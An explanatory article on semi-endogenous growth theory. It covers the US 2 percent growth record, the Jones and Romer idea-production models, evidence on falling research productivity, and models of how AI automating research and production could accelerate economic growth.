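# Steady 2 percent growth, semi-endogenous growth theory and AI

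## Steady growth and the first models of its source, 1957 to 1995

Semi-endogenous growth theory seeks to explain why income per person in rich countries keeps rising, and what sets the pace. The economist Charles Jones, now at Stanford University, proposed it in 1995. In the theory, incomes rise because people find new ideas. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so growth lasts only while research effort keeps growing. The theory has to explain the long record of income per person in the United States.

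### The 2 percent record

Output per person in the United States rose from around $3,000 a year in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, put average growth from 1870 to 2007 at 2.03 percent a year, which doubles incomes about every 35 years. A chart in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, extends the series into the 2020s and shows output per person still close to the 2 percent trend line. Economists call growth in the richest economies frontier growth, and they usually use the United States to represent the frontier.

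The steadiness is odd given how much technology changed. Electric light was still experimental in the 1870s. Electrified factories, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed, and apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate, as Jones remarked in a 2026 article quoted on Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. Growth also has no natural rate of 2 percent, since income per person in the West only roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820, from about $600 to about $1,200 in 1990 dollars.

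Growth has varied considerably around this average. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, though it was passing its old peak by 1939. Growth averaged 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, 1.8 percent from 1973 to 1995, 2.55 percent during the computer boom of the late 1990s and 1.7 percent from 2001 to 2007. Productivity has grown slowly since 2007, and some economists date the slowdown to 2003.

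In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. This accuracy concerns the level of income and is weaker evidence about the growth rate. Annual growth is so noisy that Jones's comparison of 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 could not exclude a shift of almost two percentage points in either direction. Jones's estimates also differ on whether growth was faster before or after 1929. The 1995 paper reports 1.81 percent before and 1.75 percent after, while the 2015 paper, which uses newer data and covers twenty more years, reports 1.76 and 2.23 percent.

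### Kaldor's facts

Steady growth was one of several regularities that the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor wanted growth models to reproduce. In 1957 he wrote of "remarkable historical constancies", a phrase that Smith (2019) quotes, and in 1961 he set out six "stylized facts". The 1961 paper contains no data and relies on his reading of evidence that others had assembled about the world before 1950. In *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) checked the first five facts against American and British data since the Second World War.

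| Kaldor's claim (1961) | United States and United Kingdom since 1947 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker grows at a steady rate | Broadly holds, but growth has been slower since the 1970s |
| Capital per worker keeps rising | Holds, also at a slower rate since the 1970s |
| The rate of profit on capital is steady | Holds |
| The ratio of capital to output has no trend | Holds in the US; has risen in the UK, mainly because of house prices |
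| Wages and profits take steady shares of income | Holds in the UK over the long run; labour's share has fallen in the US since 1990 |
| Productivity growth differs between countries, from 2 to 5 percent among fast growers | Many later economists drop this one |

As labour's share of income in the United States has fallen, capital's has risen. In Jones's 2015 survey, capital's share averages 34.2 percent between 1948 and 2000 and reaches 38.7 percent by 2012. Jones's 2026 simulations appear to start from 38.2 percent, so the rise has not gone away. By contrast, Smith describes an early test on American data for 1900 to 1953 that found trends in most such ratios, but not in the share of wages and one other.

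Kaldor's first five facts describe a balanced growth path, a state in which every quantity grows at a constant rate (which may be zero). The standard textbook model has such a path if technology improves at a constant rate. Output per worker and capital per worker then grow at that rate, while the return on capital and the shares of income stay constant. So it is fairly easy to match Kaldor's list by assuming steady technical progress, but hard to explain where that progress comes from.

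### What capital and labour leave unexplained

Robert Solow's growth accounting, also from 1957, shows how much hangs on that question. The method takes the growth of output, subtracts what the growth of measured capital and labour can account for, and labels the remainder total factor productivity, or TFP. In symbols:

Y = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital, H is labour adjusted for skill, and α is a number between zero and one, about a third in practice. Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. In Jones's version of the accounts, a higher ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1 percentage points of that, changes in the workforce (chiefly more schooling) contributed 0.3, and TFP contributed 2.0, or 80 percent. The TFP share is this large partly because Jones credits TFP with the growth from machines that firms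 buy as a result of higher TFP. Changes in the growth rate over time also came mostly from TFP, which contributed 3.2 points a year up to 1973, 0.8 from 1973 to 1990, 2.3 in the late 1990s and 1.1 after 2007.

TFP is a residual, so it reflects more than inventions. In 1960, for instance, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men. As other talented people entered such professions, the economy produced more from the same inputs, which raised TFP without any new ideas. Still, most growth theorists think new ideas are the main source of TFP growth over the long run. Solow's model did not explain where new ideas came from, and simply assumed a rate of technological improvement.

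### Ideas and increasing returns

Paul Romer's 1990 model, part of the work that earned him a Nobel Prize in 2018, included the search for ideas as an economic activity. He started from the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Millions of children in poor countries used to die of dehydration from diarrhoea. A few cheap minerals, salt and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, can save a child in this condition. Each packet of the mixture can treat only one child, but people can use the recipe to treat every child who needs it.

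Suppose a factory makes a thousand packets a day. If its owner builds a second one with the same machines and number of workers, output doubles. Both factories use the same recipe, so nobody has to discover it again. Doubling the rival inputs (buildings, machines and workers) is therefore enough to double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. If the stock of useful recipes doubles too, output more than doubles. Rival inputs and ideas together must have increasing returns, as long as an extra idea has any value.

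Incomes therefore depend on the total stock of ideas rather than the number of ideas per person. For capital, the amount per person matters. If a population doubles while its stock of machines stays the same, each person has half as many machines and is poorer as a result, but can still use all the same ideas.

### Why more researchers should have meant faster growth

Romer's model, and those that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and then Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built in the next two years, are elaborate. Firms in them hire researchers in the hope of profit, and patents or quality advantages protect what they find. Jones boiled the idea-producing part of all three down to one equation:

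Ȧ/A = δ·R

A is the stock of ideas and Ȧ is its yearly increase, so the left side is the growth rate of ideas. R is research effort, meaning the effective number of people looking for ideas, and δ is a constant.

The problem is that the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers, R, and is proportional to it. Five times as many researchers would turn 2 percent growth into 10 percent. If the population grows and a fixed fraction of it does research, the growth rate rises forever. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, noted that nonrival ideas generally make the size of the population affect either the long-run level of income or its long-run growth rate. In these first models it affects the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect.

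In 1995 Jones used a simple argument to test whether more research effort permanently raises growth. If a variable has a permanent effect on growth, and growth shows no permanent change, then either the variable has not changed or something else has offset its effect. Research effort had risen in all four countries he considered. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. In Japan it grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, and France and Germany also had strong upward trends. Over the same years TFP growth showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

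Jones argued that combining the four countries does not change the result, since research rose in all of them. This was his answer to the objection that ideas cross borders, which would make a single country the wrong unit. A more serious worry is that official counts miss much of what an economist would call research (Walmart and Goldman Sachs report doing none). But the prediction also fails on cruder data. The labour force was growing, so even a steady share of it in research should have pushed growth up year after year. The equation could hold only if some other force lowered productivity at an ever greater rate and offset the effect of the added researchers almost exactly. Jones called that kind of argument ad hoc, which seems right.

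### The semi-endogenous model

Jones kept Romer's nonrival ideas and changed the equation for finding them. The full treatment, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, came out in August 1995, and its abstract, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, describes a modified Romer model whose long-run growth rate depends on such things as population growth. A later and simpler version, from Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, needs only a few lines. In the simplest case:

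- Output: Y = A·L_Y
- Ideas: Ȧ/A = R^λ·A^(−β)
- People: R = s·L and L_Y = (1 − s)·L, where L grows at rate n

L is the population. A fixed share s of it does research and everyone else, L_Y, makes goods. There is no capital, because capital makes little difference to the long-run growth rate. The exponent λ allows for duplication: if it is below 1, twice as many researchers find fewer than twice as many ideas, since some of them are after the same thing. The new element is A^(−β). When β is above zero, each researcher adds less to the growth rate as the stock of ideas gets bigger. When β is zero the term disappears and the equation of the first models comes back, which is the case of fully endogenous growth. (The 1995 papers write φ for 1 − β, so their φ = 1 is the same as β = 0.)

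The long-run growth rate takes three steps.

1. Divide output by population: Y/L = A·(1 − s). Since s is fixed, income per person grows exactly as fast as ideas do.
2. On a balanced growth path Ȧ/A is constant, so R^λ·A^(−β) must be constant too. That requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A.
3. Research is a fixed share of the population, so R grows at rate n. The growth rate of ideas, and hence of income per person, is therefore

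g = λn/β

The rate is higher when the population grows faster or researchers duplicate less, and lower when the difficulty of finding ideas rises more quickly. It does not depend on the share s. The theory is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its lasting rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

A research subsidy that raises s speeds up growth temporarily. The stock of ideas moves onto a higher path, where the next improvement is harder to find, and growth falls back to λn/β. People still end up richer than they would have been, provided the subsidy does not pull too many of them out of making goods. Saving works in a similar way once capital is back in the model, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the last. Jones had evidence for this from the advanced economies since 1950, where a lasting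 rise of one percentage point in the investment rate left output per person about 1 percent higher, and nearly all of the effect on growth was over in about six years.

Jones addressed several objections to explaining income growth by population growth. Better researchers can substitute for more researchers only up to a point. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years make a researcher much more productive than an untrained one, but the next generation, with the same schooling, is no more productive than the last. Lasting growth from quality alone would require children to learn twice as much per hour when their parents know twice as much, and there is almost no evidence of that. A theorist may also object that Jones has only moved the convenient assumption, since growth at a constant rate now enters through population instead of ideas. The reply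 is that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, and there is no similar reason to expect this of ideas. Because ideas travel, n has to refer to all the countries that contribute to research. Luxembourg, for example, also grows by using ideas invented elsewhere.

### What happens if research effort stops growing

The American data suggest that β is roughly 3 and λ roughly 1. With these values, if ideas grow by 1 percent a year, A^3 grows by about 3 percent a year, so research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to sustain that rate. The number of researchers then has to double about every 23 years. In his 2021 lecture *The past and future of economic growth*, Jones called this the Red Queen interpretation, because one has to run faster and faster just to keep growth where it is.

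With these numbers, a subsidy that doubles the share of people in research immediately raises growth in ideas from 1 to 2 percent a year. Growth then falls to 1.3 percent after 23 years and 1.1 percent after 50. The stock of ideas eventually ends up only 26 percent larger than it would have been without the subsidy (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

Suppose instead that research effort stays constant from today. Then the growth rate g changes only because A grows, and it shrinks at the proportional rate β·g, so a rate that starts at g0 follows

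g(t) = g0/(1 + β·g0·t)

With g0 at 1 percent, growth falls to 0.5 percent after 33 years and 0.25 percent after 100, but never reaches zero. Over that century the stock of ideas grows by a factor of 1.59, compared with 2.7 under steady 1 percent growth. A thousand years of constant effort would about triple it.

With the same values of β and λ, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, λn/β is a third of a percent, about a sixth of the actual growth rate of American incomes since 1870. If the theory is right and β is anywhere near 3, research effort must have grown much faster than the population for a very long time.

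## How rising research effort kept growth steady: the evidence to 2022

Research effort did grow that fast, on the best available measure. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced, for the American economy as a whole and for single products and firms. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate of ideas divided by research effort, had fallen in almost every case. Where growth stayed steady, a large increase in research effort had offset the decline.

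### Measuring research effort

Research statistics mostly record spending, which covers laboratories and materials as well as people. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided this spending by a skilled wage, the average income of men with at least four years of college, to get the number of skilled people it could have hired. This is the right unit for testing models with β = 0, which predict that a constant number of people can sustain constant growth. Dividing by a price index instead would make a constant team appear to grow as real wages rise. Dividing by a single skilled wage also gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

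For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by TFP growth in each decade. It bases research effort on investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Because research productivity is TFP growth divided by research effort, it would have fallen 23-fold even if TFP growth had been perfectly steady. Slower TFP growth accounts for the rest of the fall, a factor of less than two.

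These numbers give an estimate of β. If λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A grows. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while TFP grew by a little over 1.5 percent, which makes β about 3.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Bloom and his co-authors added up the research spending of more than thirty companies and found that doubling chip density took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give figures from 8 to 26 times. Counting Intel alone gives 347 times, because Intel was tiny in 1971.

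| Case | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
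| Deaths from breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |

(The crop figures count only research on seeds, and the figures for the two diseases use clinical trials as the measure of effort.)

Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips, faster than for the economy, yet β for chips is only about 0.2 because chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period. With β at 0.2, each doubling of density makes the next one about 15 percent harder. A doubling of TFP makes further growth eight times harder if β is 3. Jones gives values of around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, which means that a doubling of yields makes further growth roughly 64 to 128 times harder.

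The crop estimates depend heavily on what counts as research. Using a wider definition that includes work on herbicides and pesticides reduces the fall in research productivity for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises. In an online appendix that uses a slightly different wage, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report a β for corn of 6.4 on the narrow definition and 3.8 on the wide one, and a β for cotton of −1.7 on the wide one. The sign of β is therefore fairly secure for most crops, but its size is uncertain.

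Life expectancy rises by a steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage, so for medicine the authors measured progress in years of life saved. They measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006 the figure was just over one. Starting in 1985 makes the decline look larger, because research productivity for cancer had been rising until the mid-1980s. When effort is measured by all publications, research productivity was lower in 2006 than in 1975 by a factor of only 1.2.

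Well-documented products may not be typical, so the authors also looked at publicly listed companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them, by an average of about 10 percent a year, though these data are of lower quality. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, mentioned on the blog Nintil, provides some evidence from outside the United States.

### More products instead of harder ideas

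The work on single products was a response to a rival theory. In the late 1990s several economists, among them Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, found a way to keep β at zero while research effort rose and growth stayed the same. They supposed that a bigger economy makes more kinds of product, and that researchers spread out over them. If N is the number of products and R/N the number of researchers working on each, the quality of a typical product grows at the rate

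Ȧ_i/A_i = δ·R/N

If the number of products (N) grows as fast as the number of researchers (R), each product has a constant number of researchers and improves at a constant rate. Economy-wide research productivity then appears to fall, even though no product has become harder to improve. This matters for policy because a subsidy that puts more researchers on each product would permanently raise the growth rate.

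Researchers can distinguish this theory from semi-endogenous growth with data on a single product, but not with national data. If the theory were right, an 18-fold increase in research on chips should have raised the growth rate of chip density 18-fold, but that rate stayed at about 35 percent a year.

A defender of constant research productivity could instead argue that every product runs into diminishing returns, but growth continues because people keep inventing new kinds of product, from steam engines to semiconductors to gene editing. Bloom and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which existing products never improve and all growth comes from new ones. This is Romer's original model, which does not fit the national data. Together, the two tests leave little room for β = 0, though neither rules out every mixture of the two kinds of growth.

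### Objections to the measure

One objection to the data is that the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college, in which case the graduate wage understates how much a given researcher's pay rose. Bloom and his co-authors tried a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster, and also GDP per person. Their estimate of β fell to about 2.5 for the economy and stayed at 0.2 for chips. Duplication among researchers (λ below 1) would also lower β, but not to zero. Unrecorded research is harder to deal with. If inventors in the 1930s worked in sheds and their successors work in corporate laboratories, official figures exaggerate the rise in effort. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge this kind of error and can only try to limit it.

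Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned the definition of research productivity, asking why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. A chip researcher today adds vastly more transistors than one in 1971, and it seems odd to call that a decline. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* concedes that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. But explaining 2 percent growth requires the percentage measure. The objection is also weaker for the economy as a whole, because when β is above 1, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

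Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, doubts that technology grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he found that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon compared how well the two rules forecast American TFP ten years ahead, using data from 1890 to 2022. The additive rule was clearly more accurate, and it also did better in most of 23 countries. On a scale where American TFP was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5 percent growth at first and about 1 percent sixty years later, so the additive rule predicts the productivity slowdown. Income per worker still rises by increasing amounts, because firms add capital as TFP rises.

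However, the yearly increment has sometimes jumped. It more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950, and Philippon finds earlier jumps in the late 1600s and early 1800s. The three authors infer that β is close to 1, but this would follow only if research effort had been roughly constant. If effort grew as fast as Bloom and his co-authors estimate, equal increments imply a β well above 1. Additive growth is therefore compatible with the semi-endogenous equation. It conflicts with the idea that growth naturally settles at 2 percent, because adding equal amounts each year makes the percentage growth rate fall towards zero.

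The most direct challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), a study of patents, first released in 2025. Fort and her co-authors point out that Bloom and his co-authors observe productivity growth, not ideas, and assume that the two move one-for-one. Fort's team linked patents to Census Bureau records of all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose overall. They fell among listed companies, but those companies' share of patents shrank from 63 to 55 percent. A firm that spent 10 percent more on research later obtained about 2.6 percent more patents early in the period and 4.8 percent more by the end. These are correlations within firms, but it is hard to see why they would strengthen if ideas were running out.

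A firm's growth also remained about as closely tied to the growth of its stock of patents. The part of growth that weakened, especially after 2002, was common to all firms, whatever they patented. Regulation or weaker competition might be responsible, or firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk made the related suggestion that ideas have become harder to sell.

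How far this contradicts semi-endogenous growth depends on what a patent measures. If each patent adds one unit to A, patents per researcher rise whenever β is below 1. A rise in patents per researcher would then be inconsistent with a β of 3 but not with a β of, for example, 0.5, and even at 0.5 lasting growth requires growing research effort. Fort and colleagues also note that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others may matter more and may be getting harder to find. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust the figure of 3, which may include obstacles to growth unrelated to discovery. It is weaker evidence that a constant number of researchers could keep growth at 2 percent.

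### Where the 2 percent came from

If lasting growth is proportional to population growth, it may seem that population growth must explain most of the American record. Jones shows that it explains less than a fifth of growth since 1950. Leaving out terms that barely changed, such as the ratio of capital to output, income per person is

y = A·M·h·ℓ, with A = (s·L)^γ

Here h is skill per worker, ℓ is the share of the population in work, and M measures how well the economy allocates people and capital. The stock of ideas A depends on the number of researchers, which is the research share s times the labour force L. The exponent γ equals λ/β in the simple model, so a β of 3 makes it one third. The growth rate of y is the sum of the growth rates of its parts.

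| Source of growth | Points per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | Measured years of schooling, times a standard estimate of what a year adds to output |
| More people in work | 0.2 | Measured: from about 55 to 62 percent of the population |
| A rising share of researchers | 0.7 | What remains after all the other entries |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Assumed, on the basis of one study |
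| Population growth | 0.3 | Assumed γ of 1/3, times assumed labour force growth of 1 percent |

Education and employment together explain 0.7 points, which leaves 1.3 for TFP. Jones then "pencils in" 0.3 points for better allocation. The number comes from an estimate of how much the American economy gained between 1960 and 2010 as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Other research found that allocation within manufacturing got worse, though much of the apparent decline may be measurement error.

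That leaves 1 percent a year for ideas, which Jones divides between growth in the labour force and growth in the share of workers who do research. He sets γ at one third, which implies that research effort grew by 3 percent a year, with 1 percent coming from the labour force and 2 percent from the rising research share. The number of researchers in the United States grew at a similar rate, 3.4 percent a year, from 1981 to 2003. But the split is sensitive to γ. If γ were 1, the labour force's growth of 1 percent a year would account for all the growth in ideas.

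Four of the five entries have an upper limit. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later cohorts have not gone beyond that. The shares of people who work and who do research cannot exceed 100 percent, and allocation cannot improve once it is perfect. When these sources run out, only population growth is left, and a β of 3 implies that growth falls to roughly 0.3 percent a year. With γ at 1 it would be 1 percent, so the slowdown is more certain than its size. Jones acknowledges that the data on skills and research may be wrong enough to change these conclusions.

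Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States, its growth fell from 3.4 percent a year before 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. With China and Russia included, growth barely slowed, from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, but it is unclear how much of China's research in those years advanced the frontier and how much was catching up.

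### How quickly growth would fade

Suppose the research share stops rising, so that the growth of ideas drifts from its current rate g0 down to its long-run rate g*. The drift gets slower as growth nears g*, and Jones measures its speed by the time it takes to go halfway:

t = ln((g0 + g*)/g0)/(β·g*)

If growth in ideas starts at 2 percent and tends to 1 percent, half of the fall takes about 14 years when β is 3, 41 years when β is 1 and about 200 years when β is 0.2. Growth falls faster when β is high because each improvement makes the next one much harder. In the accounts above, growth in ideas slows from 1 percent to a third of a percent, and with β at 3 half of that fall takes 29 years. In an economy that resembled the chip industry, where β is about 0.2, a past expansion of research could keep growth above its long-run rate for centuries.

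The long-run rate of 0.3 percent assumes that the population keeps growing. Between 2015 and 2020 women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children, and in China also 1.7, below the two or slightly more that keep a population stable. If the number of researchers shrinks at a rate η, the stock of ideas never passes a ceiling:

A_max = A0·(1 + β·g0/(λη))^(1/β)

If β = 3, λ = 1, ideas are growing by 1 percent today and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas eventually levels off at 59 percent above its current level. Fully endogenous growth, where β = 0, also has a ceiling, at 2.7 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. In these models, an average of 2.2 children per family leads to endless growth and an average of 1.9 leads to stagnation, though families might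 see little difference between the two.

The number of researchers could keep growing for a long time, even with a falling population. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are researchers. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few of them had the education to do research. If development tripled the number of researchers, incomes would eventually be 44 percent higher. If it multiplied the number by seven, they would be 91 percent higher. Jones estimates that half of this gain, spread over a century, would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Félix Brouillette that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points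 a year over the next century. At the top of both ranges, annual growth would be about 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent, but this increase would also be temporary.

The model does not require the separate contributions to add up to 2 percent. It takes schooling, women's employment, discrimination and the share of researchers as given, and each changed for different reasons. On Jones's figures, steady growth since 1950 has come mostly from temporary increases, and nothing in the theory ensures that others will replace them as they end.

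## What happens when machines do the research: the theory of 2017 to 2023

Machines that do research are one possible replacement. In the models so far, only people find ideas, and a richer economy produces more machines but not more people. If machines do part of the research, new ideas raise output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines help find more ideas. Aghion, Jones and Jones built this feedback into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter written in 2017 and published in 2019. They treated AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine.

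### A threshold for automated research

Jones gives the simplest version in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, which appeared in its final form in 2022. Research consists of many tasks, and machines do a share f of them. Let K be the stock of machines and other capital, and R the number of human researchers. With λ set to 1, the equation for ideas becomes

Ȧ/A = K^f·R^(1−f)·A^(−β)

People still make all the goods, so Y = A·L_Y as before. The long-run growth rate again takes three steps.

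1. People invest a fixed share of output, so in the long run capital grows in proportion to output. Output is proportional to A·L, and therefore K is too.
2. Human researchers are a fixed share of the population L. Putting A·L in place of K and L in place of R makes Ȧ/A proportional to L·A^(f−β).
3. On a balanced growth path this expression is constant. L grows at rate n, so ideas must grow at the rate

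g = n/(β − f)

With no automation, this growth rate is the earlier n/β. Automation has the same effect as a lower β, because each new idea makes the next one harder to find but also pays for more machines to look for it. Once f reaches β, there is no balanced growth path, and growth accelerates without limit. If f is above β, the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date, so something outside the model would have to limit growth before then.

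With the β of 0.2 estimated for computer chips, the threshold is 20 percent of research tasks. But with that β and population growth of 1 percent, an economy would grow by 5 percent a year in the long run even without automating any research, far more than the United States has ever sustained. With the β of 3 estimated for the whole economy, the threshold is 3, which f can never reach because it cannot exceed 1. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating all research raises long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach the same result in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, though they expect a temporary boom as capital pours into research.

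So automated research can cause an explosion by itself only if β is at most 1. The doubts about the figure of 3 therefore matter, because if the true value is 0.5, machines would need to do only half of all research tasks to cause one.

### When machines also make the goods

The result changes if machines can do all the work in goods production as well as in research. Output is then Y = A·K. If people invest a share i of output, capital grows at the rate i·A, ignoring depreciation. Ideas grow at the rate K·A^(−β).

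Suppose the growth rate of ideas were constant. K would then have to grow at β times that rate, which is also constant. But K grows at i·A, which keeps rising because A does. The growth rate of ideas cannot keep falling either, because the machine workforce K expands ever faster, and its growth rate would eventually exceed β times that of ideas for any fixed β. Growth therefore has to accelerate, and a high β only delays the explosion.

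Automation does not have to be complete. If machines do a share f of research tasks and a share f_Y of goods tasks, Trammell and Korinek's condition for an explosion is

f/(1 − f_Y) > β

If β is 3 and research is fully automated, the explosion starts once machines do more than two thirds of goods production. Aghion and colleagues had already argued that partial automation could be enough. Jones's annotated copy of their chapter marks the last step of their proof of this as wrong and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one.

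All this assumes there is always a better idea to find. Jones points out that if there is a best possible technology, fully automated research would reach it in finite time. A would then stay at its maximum, and output would be a fixed multiple of capital. In this outcome, which Jones compares to the plot of a science fiction novel, the economy could keep growing at a constant rate by building more copies of the same machines, for as long as it had the matter and energy to build them.

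### A century of automation without faster growth

Jones also points out that American growth has not risen, even though f presumably has, because computers, lasers, better laboratories and the internet have been taking over research tasks for a century. How serious a difficulty this is for the theory depends on β. If β is 3, a rise in f from zero to one half lifts long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.4 percent, too small a change to detect in such noisy data. If β is 0.2, the same rise would have caused explosive growth.

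The difficulty is greater for goods production. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, income per person grows at the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − f_Y, where f_Y is both the share of tasks automated and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Raising the share of tasks automated from one third to one half would speed up growth by a third and raise capital's share of income from 33 to 50 percent. Factories mechanised throughout the twentieth century, but capital's share stayed near a third for most of it.

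One answer is that automation prevented a slowdown. This may well be right, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how fast incomes would have grown if researchers had kept using the tools of 1920.

Aghion and colleagues gave a different answer, based on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula n/(β − f) assumes that σ equals 1, which means that enough of one task can compensate for any shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

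Suppose a product requires design and assembly, and the economy starts with one unit of each. Machines take over design and produce more and more of it, while assembly stays at one unit. If σ is 1, output is the square root of design times assembly. If σ is one half, output is 2/(1/design + 1/assembly).

| Units of design | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 1/2 | Design's share of spending if σ = 1/2 |
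|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 | almost 0% |

When σ is one half, more design can at most double output. Assembly is the weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Design becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes to assembly. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. As farming and manufacturing have become far more productive, their share of the economy has shrunk, while the share of services that improve slowly has grown. Computers now do arithmetic about a hundred billion times faster than they did in the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

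In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy gave an example of what this means for research. Suppose each research task needs 1 percent more human hours every year to keep progress steady, because ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose also that machines take over 1 percent of the tasks every year. The researchers they replace move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets about 1 percent more people, and growth stays the same. Growth speeds up only if machines take over tasks faster or take over all of them.

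In the more general version by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year. As long as machines are plentiful relative to people, ideas then grow at the rate

g = (n + θ/(1 − σ))/β

With σ at one half, automating 0.2 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as making the number of researchers grow 0.4 percentage points faster. This raises growth but does not make it accelerate. When the same idea is applied to goods production, labour keeps about two thirds of income even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

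This explanation can fit both steady growth and stable income shares, but only if automation happens at a suitable pace, which Aghion and colleagues had to assume. In another of their simulations, automation keeps capital's share constant while growth accelerates. They acknowledge that economists know too little about automation to predict its pace. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a rival explanation, that people invent new tasks for themselves as fast as machines take over old ones.

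### People as the earlier feedback

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued from the same theory that explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, was plausible this century. His report for the foundation Open Philanthropy starts from a longer record than Kaldor's. By the estimates he used, world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900.

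Semi-endogenous theory can explain this acceleration. When food was scarce, better techniques fed more people, and more people found more techniques. Population therefore grew when output grew, as capital does in the automated economy. Around 1880 this loop broke in the richer countries, as families had fewer children even though incomes were rising. Growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. AI systems that could replace workers would restore the loop, since a richer economy could build more of them.

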